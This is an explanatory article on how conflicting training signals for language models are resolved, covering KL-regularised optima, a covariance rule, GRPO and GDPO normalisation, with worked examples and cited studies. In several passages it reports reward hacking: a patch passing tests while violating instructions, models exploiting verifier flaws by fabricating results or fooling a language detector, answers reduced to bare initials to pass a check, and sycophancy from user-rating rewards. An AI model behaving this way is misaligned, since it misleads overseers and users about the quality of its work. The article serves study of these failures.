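# When training signals for a language model contradict each other, which one wins

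## The four kinds of training signal and how each reaches the model

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. Pretraining teaches it to continue text from a very large corpus, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training uses several sources of information about what a good answer looks like, which are called supervision channels. Developers write rules for the model, collect example answers for it to imitate, ask people or other models to compare answers, and run automatic checks such as unit tests. The channels often agree, but when they disagree about an output, training still ends with a single set of weights (the numbers that determine what the model produces), so it resolves the disagreement even if nobody decided how it should.

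Nathan Lambert's textbook *RLHF Book* (2026) divides post-training into three methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples; preference fine-tuning, which uses comparisons; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks. It lists no separate method for written rules.

### Two patches that the channels rank differently

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a patch to Django, a Python framework for building websites. The patch removes the code that adds sort expressions to a database query's grouping. It passes the designated tests, which use only the default sort order, but it also removes those expressions from the grouping when a query explicitly sets its own sort order. A judge working from written criteria marked the requirement as unmet.

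In this example, the patch above is patch A, and the remaining details are invented. The instructions said to leave explicit ordering alone. Unlike A, a rival patch B follows that instruction, but it fails a test that imports a helper function B doesn't have and the task never named. OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark, cited in the same paper, found a real test like this, which imports a helper called get_annotation that the task description never specified. The user prefers A, which comes with a short diff and a confident summary, to B, which comes with a longer diff and a more hesitant summary. The demonstrations come from engineers who, like B, narrow a faulty condition and keep the mechanism around it.

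So the tests and the user's preference rank A above B, while the written instruction and the demonstrations rank B above A. Two channels conflict when they rank the same pair of outputs in opposite orders. A tie is not a conflict. If B had also passed, the tests would have scored the two patches equally and would not have pushed the model toward either one.

### How demonstrations, preference models and verifiers change the weights

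Training treats the model as a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ for prompt $x$. A training signal changes the model's behaviour by raising some of these probabilities and lowering others.

Demonstrations do it by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers minimise this loss, averaged over their example responses:

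$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is the example response, $|y|$ its length in tokens (word pieces), $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to what the demonstrator wrote. It has no term for bad answers, so Patch A becomes less likely only because probabilities sum to one. A token of boilerplate has the same weight as the token where the engineer chose to keep the mechanism.

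A preference model is a separate network that scores answers. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers train the network to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formulation, the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The trained network can score answers that nobody has compared, so a person's preference for patch A reaches the policy indirectly, as a generalisation from other comparisons. DeepSeek-AI's report on an open reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a helpfulness model trained on comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model. The earlier model judged each pair four times, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs on which the scores clearly differed.

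A verifier computes its score directly. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented set of models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that replaces the preference model in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a function that checks the answer. For code, the check is usually a test suite. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes taking a merged change from GitHub, separating the fix from its tests, and requiring the tests to fail before the fix and pass after it. This shows that the tests detect something, but not that they match the written task, and the team found tasks whose tests covered functionality unrelated to the description or expected a typing error in the output. Test suites also examine only the final state of the code, so their results don't show how the agent reached it.

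Scores from preference models and verifiers enter the weights by the same route. The model writes an answer, the scorer returns a number, and the policy gradient turns the number into an update:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

$J$ is the quantity that training increases, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over answers sampled from the current policy, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction to move the weights to make answer $y$ more likely. The large bracket sets how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

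The subtracted term in the bracket is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with weight $\beta$. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the reference is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. This gives the demonstrations some influence on the reinforcement learning stage, even though none appear in it. That influence can be weak. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04, while the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

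Most implementations also compare an answer with other attempts at the same prompt before updating. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheap way of doing this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples $G$ answers to one prompt and converts the reward $r_i$ of answer $i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four patches, and one passes the tests and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The passing patch has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so if the passing patch also deleted the explicit ordering, training reinforces the deletion as strongly as the lines that fixed the bug. If all four patches pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing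 from the reward on that prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), expresses all these methods as the gradient of a token's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for demonstrations and, for GRPO, essentially the advantage with a correction for the KL penalty. Signals with such different origins can conflict because they all change the same probabilities.

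The channel through which a training signal reaches the model can matter as much as the signal's content. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes attempts to make a corporate assistant obey checkable constraints on its answers. The developers started with demonstrations, which do not directly optimise strict compliance. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate preference model. Compliance did not improve, and answers became about one and a half times as long. They then used GRPO to reward the model whenever an answer passed an automatic check. Measured compliance rose quickly, but answers became short and unhelpful; in one case the model gave only the initials that the constraint required and left the question unanswered. The two methods had opposite effects on answer length, though this is a development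 team's account of successive attempts rather than a controlled comparison.

### Why written rules have no gradient of their own

A written rule is text with no score or target tokens attached, so it provides no gradient for updating the weights. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, as "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec is written mainly for people. One reason OpenAI gives for models departing from it is that training can inadvertently teach behaviour inconsistent with it.

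For a rule to change the weights, developers have to turn it into something training can use, such as data generated from the rule. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data: material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations to which the constitution is relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. This process turns the rule into demonstrations and preferences, which include any errors made in the conversion.

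A rule can also go into a grader's prompt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and the results combine into a single reward. *OPD Before RL* (2026) uses its rubrics twice. First, a teacher model with the rubric in its prompt supplies token-by-token targets to a student model. Then a judge scores the student's answers against the same rubric, and the scores serve as the reward for GRPO. The student never receives the rubric but may still end up following its criteria.

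A rule can also act as a filter on training data. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), a program replays an agent's actions and counts those that a written policy would forbid. One version of the method fine-tunes the model only on runs that completed the task with no forbidden actions. Rules can also reach a model through labels. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a safety model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, labeled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines, so the guidelines affected that model only through the labels.

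The remaining route is to state the rule only in the prompt. This changes what the model writes, since the model conditions on its prompt, but not which answers earn reward. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, shows the difference with two rewards for the same tasks. One is the task reward $R$ alone. The other is $R - \lambda I$, where $I$ equals 1 if the agent broke a stated requirement and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The prompt states the requirement in both cases, but only the second reward penalizes a violation. Shen's criterion for a conflict is stricter than the pairwise one. It requires that the agent be able to complete the task within the rules and that the best rule-breaking run earn more reward than the best compliant run.

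The same applies to the instruction about explicit ordering if it appears only in the prompt. Patch A passes and patch B fails, so the update makes A more likely, and nothing in the calculation represents the instruction. A rule can therefore lose even when no other channel outweighs it.

### Conflicts inside one update and between stages

Some conflicts happen inside a single update because developers add rewards together. The last reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* sums a reward for reasoning tasks, a reward for general tasks and a reward for language consistency, which is the share of the model's reasoning written in the target language. When the developers tested training with and without the language consistency reward, they found that it slightly reduced performance. They kept it because people find single-language reasoning easier to read.

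Two scores can compete even when developers don't add them together. DeepSeek assigned each general query to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only the matching preference model scored it. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division, with correctness checks for verifiable tasks and a preference model plus penalties for open-ended ones. No single answer then receives contradictory scores, but all the updates change the same weights, so a habit rewarded on one kind of prompt can carry over to the other. Developers can also add a score based on demonstrations to the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a second model to tell the policy's answers from human ones, and rewards the policy both for correctness and for resembling the human examples.

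Other conflicts arise between stages, where the signals are not added together. Lambert gives the sequence for Tülu 3 as about a million demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, then verifier rewards on roughly ten thousand prompts. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, and its objective normally contains no term for the earlier channel, except a KL penalty where developers keep one. Earlier training also affects which answers the model samples. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces, so if the demonstrations have made patch A very rare, the tests will seldom reward it.

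One training signal can also shape the data used for a later one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how outputs that a reward favoured can become supervised fine-tuning data, so that the model is then trained to imitate what the reward preferred.

### What it means for a channel to win

A channel wins a conflict when the model's behaviour moves toward the outputs that channel ranks higher, and would not have done so without it. Suppose the model writes patches like A more often after training. Both the tests and the preference model favoured A, so the change alone does not show which of them caused it. Training again without the tests can separate the two. If A still becomes more common, the tests were not needed, and if it does not, they won. Sometimes either channel would have been enough, in which case the effect disappears only when both are removed. Retraining a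 commercial-scale model is expensive, which is one reason companies' accounts of their own models tend to establish less than small experiments do.

A training signal can win whether or not anyone intended it to. DeepSeek's developers measured how much the language reward reduced performance and chose to keep it. Hybrid Post-Training, a method in the survey by Wang and colleagues, builds the decision into the algorithm. The model attempts each prompt several times, and a fixed threshold on its success rate determines whether it learns from the verifier or from a demonstration. In silent arbitration, by contrast, weights, scales, data shares or the order of training settle a conflict without anyone choosing or recording the outcome.

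OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a commercial pipeline that can include all of these signals. The company fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The demonstrations come before the rewards, so the two can conflict across stages, while the rewards compete with one another within the same updates. OpenAI says that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the final behaviour, but the post does not give the weights. In April 2025 the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. It withdrew the resulting model within days because the model flattered people.

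## The arithmetic that decides between conflicting signals

The usual way to train on several rewards at once is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. For an idealised policy, one formula then gives the probability of every output at the end of training, and another gives the direction in which any behaviour changes during training. Real networks don't follow either formula exactly, but the formulas show which quantities matter.

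### The optimum of a weighted sum under a KL penalty

Let channel $k$ give output $y$ the reward $r_k(x,y)$ with weight $w_k$, so that the total is $R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a prompt $x$ maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The probabilities must also sum to one. Attaching a multiplier $\lambda$ to that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

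$$R(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation for a single reward. The result is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory.

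Now compare two outputs for the same prompt, a compliant one $c$ that follows a written rule and a violating one $v$ that breaks it. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(c\mid x)}{\pi^*(v\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\big[r_k(x,c)-r_k(x,v)\big]$$

The left side is the log-odds of the two outputs, which is positive when the trained model favours $c$ and negative when it favours $v$. If the reference model comes from supervised fine-tuning, the first term on the right reflects the demonstrations. The second term reflects the rewards from verifiers, preference models and rule graders. Changing $\beta$ shifts the balance between the demonstrations and the rewards, but not the balance among the rewards.

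### A worked example with four channels

Suppose the demonstrations make the compliant output nine times as likely as the violating one, which contributes $\log 9$, or about 2.20, to the log-odds of compliance. The verifier scores the violating output higher by 1, with weight 1. A rule grader scores the compliant output higher by 1, with weight 0.5, and the preference model scores the compliant output higher by 0.2, with weight 1. The net reward difference, compliant minus violating, is $-1+0.5+0.2=-0.3$, which favours the violating output.

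| Rule weight | $\beta$ | Net reward for compliance | Log-odds of compliance | Share of violating output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.80 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.70 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 3.20 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 2.70 | 6% |

At $\beta=0.1$ the violating output wins, even though three of the four channels favour compliance. With the same rewards, compliance wins once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.137. A rule weight above 0.8 makes the net reward positive, and compliance then wins at any $\beta$ because the demonstrations and the net reward both favour it.

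At DeepSeek-R1's first-stage $\beta$ of 0.001, a net reward of 0.3 for one output would outweigh demonstrations that favoured the other, unless they favoured it by about $10^{130}$ to 1 or more.

The formula also shows why weights alone are a poor guide to influence. A signal's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the difference between its scores, so at equal weights, a preference model whose scores differ by 5 between typical answers has five times the influence of a verifier whose scores differ by 1. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists this sensitivity to scale among the main weaknesses of weighted sums. Standardising rewards within a group, as GRPO does, changes the effective weights again.

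### The covariance rule

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran for long enough. To see how it gets there, take an idealised policy that is tabular, meaning that each output has its own adjustable score, and update it with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the output probabilities. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the resulting update. Each step multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of the step size $\eta$ times its value, here its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For small steps, and leaving the KL penalty aside, the probability of $y$ changes at the rate

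$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\eta\,\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-\bar R\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. Biologists know this as the replicator equation: types with above-average fitness spread.

Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an output has some feature, such as breaking the rule, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the equation by $f(y)$ and summing over outputs gives the rate at which the feature's frequency changes:

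$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[f]=\eta\,\text{Cov}(f,R)=\eta\sum_k w_k\,\text{Cov}(f,r_k)$$

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, here across the model's answers to one prompt. In the worked example, violations start at 10% of outputs. The verifier's covariance with violation is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, the rule grader contributes $-0.045$ after weighting, and the preference model contributes $-0.018$. The sum is $+0.027$, so violations become more common from the first step. The KL penalty has no effect at first, when the policy still equals the reference model. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and stops the change at the log-odds given earlier. Without a penalty, $t$ steps multiply each probability by $\exp(\eta t R)$ before rescaling. This gives the same policy as the optimum with $\beta=1/(\eta t)$, so stopping early acts like a penalty.

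Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They retrained a preference model so that it scored headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources higher or lower. They fixed their forecasts before carrying out 54 training runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The covariance between a feature and the change in reward correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose forecast had the same sign from every starting policy. It also explained 82% of the standardised change after 200 steps. A forecast based only on the score attached to each feature explained 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length. Both percentages exclude two of the eight edited models, under which many answers reached the length limit.

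A channel that gives every sampled answer the same score has zero covariance with everything, so it has no effect, however large its weight. A score that varies between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt also has no effect, because the model does not determine which prompts it gets.

A behaviour that the model never samples has no covariance with any reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that in their model of GRPO, a way of answering with zero initial probability stays at zero. Real models rarely give an output exactly zero probability, but a rare enough behaviour may still never be sampled during training. The runs by Wang, Zhang and colleagues used 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt at each step, or 102,400 answers over 200 steps, so a one-in-a-million behaviour would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing. The log-odds formula does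 not account for this limit, since under it a small enough $\beta$ can in principle lift any output above the rest.

The rule also applies to features that no channel scores. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded it only for correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion in the test, because agreeing with suggestions had been correlated with reward.

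A channel's average score can fall for the same reason, even when the channel is part of the reward. In the worked example, the rule grader's weighted variance raises its average score by 0.045, but the verifier lowers it by 0.09 and the preference model raises it by only 0.018.

### Where neural networks depart from the formulas

Most training uses ordinary gradients, which barely move rare outputs. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) resembles the replicator equation but doesn't quite match it. For a behaviour of probability $p$ competing with one alternative, the replicator equation gives a rate of change proportional to $p(1-p)$, while Rad and colleagues derive a rate for GRPO proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2$. At $p=0.01$, the GRPO rate is about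 a hundred times slower for the same difference in advantage. When several ways of answering earn equal reward, their model converges on whichever was most common at the start, so a habit from the demonstrations can grow even when no reward favours it.

A network's outputs also share parameters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) splits the change in an output's score into two parts. One part comes from the output's own advantage, and the other comes from every other output, weighted by how similar the two outputs' internal features are. An output with below-average reward can therefore gain probability if it resembles outputs with high reward.

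In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a tie in which the verifier gives a reward of 1 both to correct answers and to some wrong ones. The log-odds formula predicts that the ratio between the two stays fixed, but with shared parameters it can drift towards the wrong answers for two reasons. First, the accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, which increases that share. Second, the change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may also make accepted errors more likely relative to correct answers. This second effect can instead favour correct answers, and when it does so strongly, the accepted errors' share falls.

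Training also stops before the optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ and found that the initial response did not depend on it, as the covariance rule predicts. The response then levelled off at about half of what the optimum implies. Covariances also go out of date as the policy changes. They forecast how each edit would affect the gap between the preference model's score and that of stronger judges. Their predicted ranking of the edits was nearly right over the first 30 steps. By step 200 it had reversed for the planted edits, though it held for real upgrades of the preference model.

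With a very small penalty, the optimum still keeps the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded outputs. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network that cannot represent this optimum tends to collapse onto a few valid outputs, because these are easy to produce reliably.

Common algorithms also clip their updates. Once an output's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value, moving it further in that direction doesn't improve the training objective in that update, so a large reward difference changes the policy less than proportionally. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including one in which restoring clipping raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

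### Sums, minimums, power means, constraints and gates

In a weighted sum, a gain on one signal offsets a loss on another at a fixed rate. Suppose one output scores 1 for the task and 0 for compliance, another scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.45 on both. With weight $w$ on the task and $1-w$ on compliance, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the compromise never has the highest total. If the three outputs start out equally likely and $\beta=0.01$, moving $w$ from 0.48 to 0.52 raises the task-only output's share of answers from about 2% to about 98%.

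The weighted sum can select some compromises. One that scored 0.6 on both would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives an example from a model trained on weighted sums of helpfulness and harmlessness, with the weights stated in the prompt. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when all was on harmlessness. At equal weights, it listed animals and advised checking local laws and licences.

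A policy can score well on average without ever producing a compromise. If it alternates between the two extreme outputs described above, it averages 0.5 on each channel, which is higher than the compromise scores on either, but every answer fails one channel completely.

Other ways of combining the scores treat the three outputs differently:

| Combination of task score $t$ and compliance $s$ | Task only (1, 0) | Compliance only (0, 1) | Compromise (0.45, 0.45) |
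|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Power mean, exponent 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Gate: $t$ if $s\ge 0.4$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Hard constraint: highest $t$ with $s\ge 0.4$ | Excluded | 0 | 0.45 |

The power mean of two scores $t$ and $s$ is $(w_1t^q+w_2s^q)^{1/q}$, where the weights sum to one. When $q$ is 1, this is the weighted sum. Lowering $q$ gives the smaller score more influence, and the mean approaches the minimum as $q$ goes to minus infinity. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used an exponent of 0.2 to combine accuracy with measures of whether a model's reasoning depended on the question and whether its answer depended on the reasoning.

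Hard constraints suit priorities that no amount of task success should outweigh, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends them for such cases. But if the constraint applies to average compliance, a policy can meet a floor of 0.4 by giving the compliance-only output 40% of the time and the task-only output the rest. A penalty for each violation is still added to the task score, so it acts as a hard constraint only if it is large enough.

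Minimums and gates provide no training signal when no sampled output does well on every channel. In the worked example, suppose the verifier and the rule grader both score 0 or 1. The compliant output fails the verifier and the violating one fails the rule, so the minimum of the two scores is 0 for both outputs. Only the demonstrations and the preference model then determine each output's share, and at $\beta=0.1$ the violating output's share drops from 69% to about 1.5%. This result is safer, but the model isn't trained towards passing the verifier until it produces an output that both passes the verifier and complies with the rule.

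Shang and colleagues compared the two approaches on prompts with a pair of checkable constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could teach only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In other cases, partial credit taught both constraints and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so initial difficulty alone does not determine which reward works better.

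Developers can also change the reward weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that this achieves better trade-offs than fixed weights, in fewer training steps.

### When an imperfect reward does harm

The covariance rule also shows when training on a flawed reward lowers the intended one. Let $r^*$ be the reward that developers intended and $r$ the one they use. For the idealised policy, the average of $r^*$ changes at the rate $\eta\,\text{Cov}(r^*,r)$, so it falls only if outputs that score higher on $r$ tend to score lower on $r^*$.

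If a verifier's errors are random and depend only on whether the answer is correct, the covariance is $J\,\text{Var}(r^*)$, where $J$ is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The model learns whenever $J$ is positive, and noise only slows the learning. Rad and colleagues reach the same condition for GRPO. When they trained a model on Python tasks with artificial noise, it switched from learning to unlearning at $J=0$, as predicted. The evidence that Gupta and Joshi collect fits the condition less well. One 7-billion-parameter model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, against 76% without noise, but another model collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4.

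Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and mostly reasoned correctly, but its accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and then made up a result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

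The difference depended on how common the associated behaviour was at the start and how much more or less correct than average the answers showing it were. Apart from GRPO's rescaling, the product of these two quantities is the covariance between the behaviour and the intended reward. Error rates alone predicted the damage poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but did more damage.

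Rejecting correct answers did much less harm in the same experiments. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector. Both then kept improving at arithmetic.

Some reward errors help training. Shang and colleagues prove that an output with a moderate reward can gain so much probability early on that training stalls there for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly giving that output a low reward prevents this. Errors on very unlikely outputs hardly matter in their analysis, even with exact gradients. The proofs assume a simplified policy and a single prompt. Measures of preference-model quality based on this analysis correlated only weakly with training results.

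Developers cannot count on noticing a harmful error from the rewards alone. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the complete training record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. To fix this, they independently check whether some accepted answers are correct and use the results to correct the update. This reversed the decline in correctness in a language model whose reward had been rising as correctness fell.

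## Two rewards in one update: GRPO and GDPO on tool use and mathematics

When developers train with GRPO on a weighted sum of rewards, the weights they choose can be poor predictors of which reward wins, because GRPO standardises the total within each group of answers.

### The larger spread acts as the larger weight

Suppose a model writes four patches for the same bug. Two pass the tests, and a preference model scores the four patches 2, 6, 4 and 8. Both rewards have a weight of 1.

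| Patch | Tests | Preference score | Total | Advantage from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.21 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.73 | −1.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.21 | 0.34 |

GRPO uses the advantages computed from the total reward. These rank the patches in the same order as the preference model does, and GRPO most strongly reinforces patch 4, which fails the tests.

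Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, explain why. Any reward can be written as $r_k=\mu_k+\sigma_k z_k$, where $\mu_k$ is its mean in the group, $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation and $z_k$ the standardised score. Adding the rewards gives

$$\sum_k r_k=\sum_k\mu_k+\sum_k\sigma_k z_k$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the first sum, and then divides the rest by a single number. Each standardised score therefore has a weight of $\sigma_k$, or $w_k\sigma_k$ if the developers also set a weight $w_k$. In the example, the spreads are 0.5 for the tests and 2.24 for the preference model, so the preference model has about 4.5 times the influence.

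These hidden weights change from prompt to prompt. If all four patches pass, the test reward is the same for each, so the preference model alone determines their advantages. Lowering its weight to 0.01 would not reduce its influence on that prompt, because the weight scales both the differences in total reward and the standard deviation they are divided by, so it cancels. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a reward that dominates the spread when other rewards also vary. Its experiments added a prediction reward to the training of language-model agents, and training collapsed at every coefficient tested across a tenfold range.

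*CorrGRPO* (2026) analyses a further effect of the shared denominator. The denominator includes the variance of every reward and the covariance of every pair, so a reward on a large scale can dominate it, and rewards that rise and fall together make it larger. This changes how much a prompt counts in training but not the balance among the rewards on that prompt.

### Different results, identical advantages

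In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA described a second problem in *GDPO*. They consider two answers to a prompt and two pass/fail rewards, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (This is the sample standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers minus one. The version used in the table above would give advantages of −1 and +1.) If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives the same advantages. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages. An answer therefore gets no more credit for beating the other on both rewards than for beating it on one.

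*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that standardising the rewards of two answers keeps only the sign of their difference. When the rewards favour different answers, the update therefore favours the one with the higher total just as strongly whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10.

The NVIDIA group's remedy, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward before adding. For answer $j$ and reward $k$,

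$$A_k^{(j)}=\frac{r_k^{(j)}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},\qquad A^{(j)}=\sum_k w_kA_k^{(j)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group of answers to the same prompt. A last step standardises $A^{(j)}$ over the whole batch of prompts, so that the updates don't grow as developers add rewards. In the two-answer case, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. The last column of the table above shows the four patches before the batch step. Patch 2, which passes and has the second-highest preference score, comes out on top.

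When each of two answers scores higher on a different reward, each reward contributes +0.71 to its higher-scoring answer and −0.71 to the other before weighting, regardless of the reward's scale. Only the nominal weights therefore determine which answer wins, and equal weights produce a tie.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also write that GDPO can distinguish answers whose totals all tie, such as three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. This is wrong when the two rewards have equal weights. The separate advantages are not zero, but the second set is the first with its signs reversed, so they cancel for every answer even though GDPO has fixed the problem of scale.

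### Tool calling, mathematics and coding

The first experiment trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to call software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 compared the model's calls with the right ones. Training ran for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four answers per prompt. The results below are scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, averaged over five runs.

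| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but skips dividing by the standard deviation gives different advantages to total rewards of 1 and 2, but the model trained with it never learned the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to instability, but a simpler explanation may be that the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. Ordinary GRPO enlarges format differences on prompts where all the responses tie on correctness, and without the division those differences stay small on every prompt.

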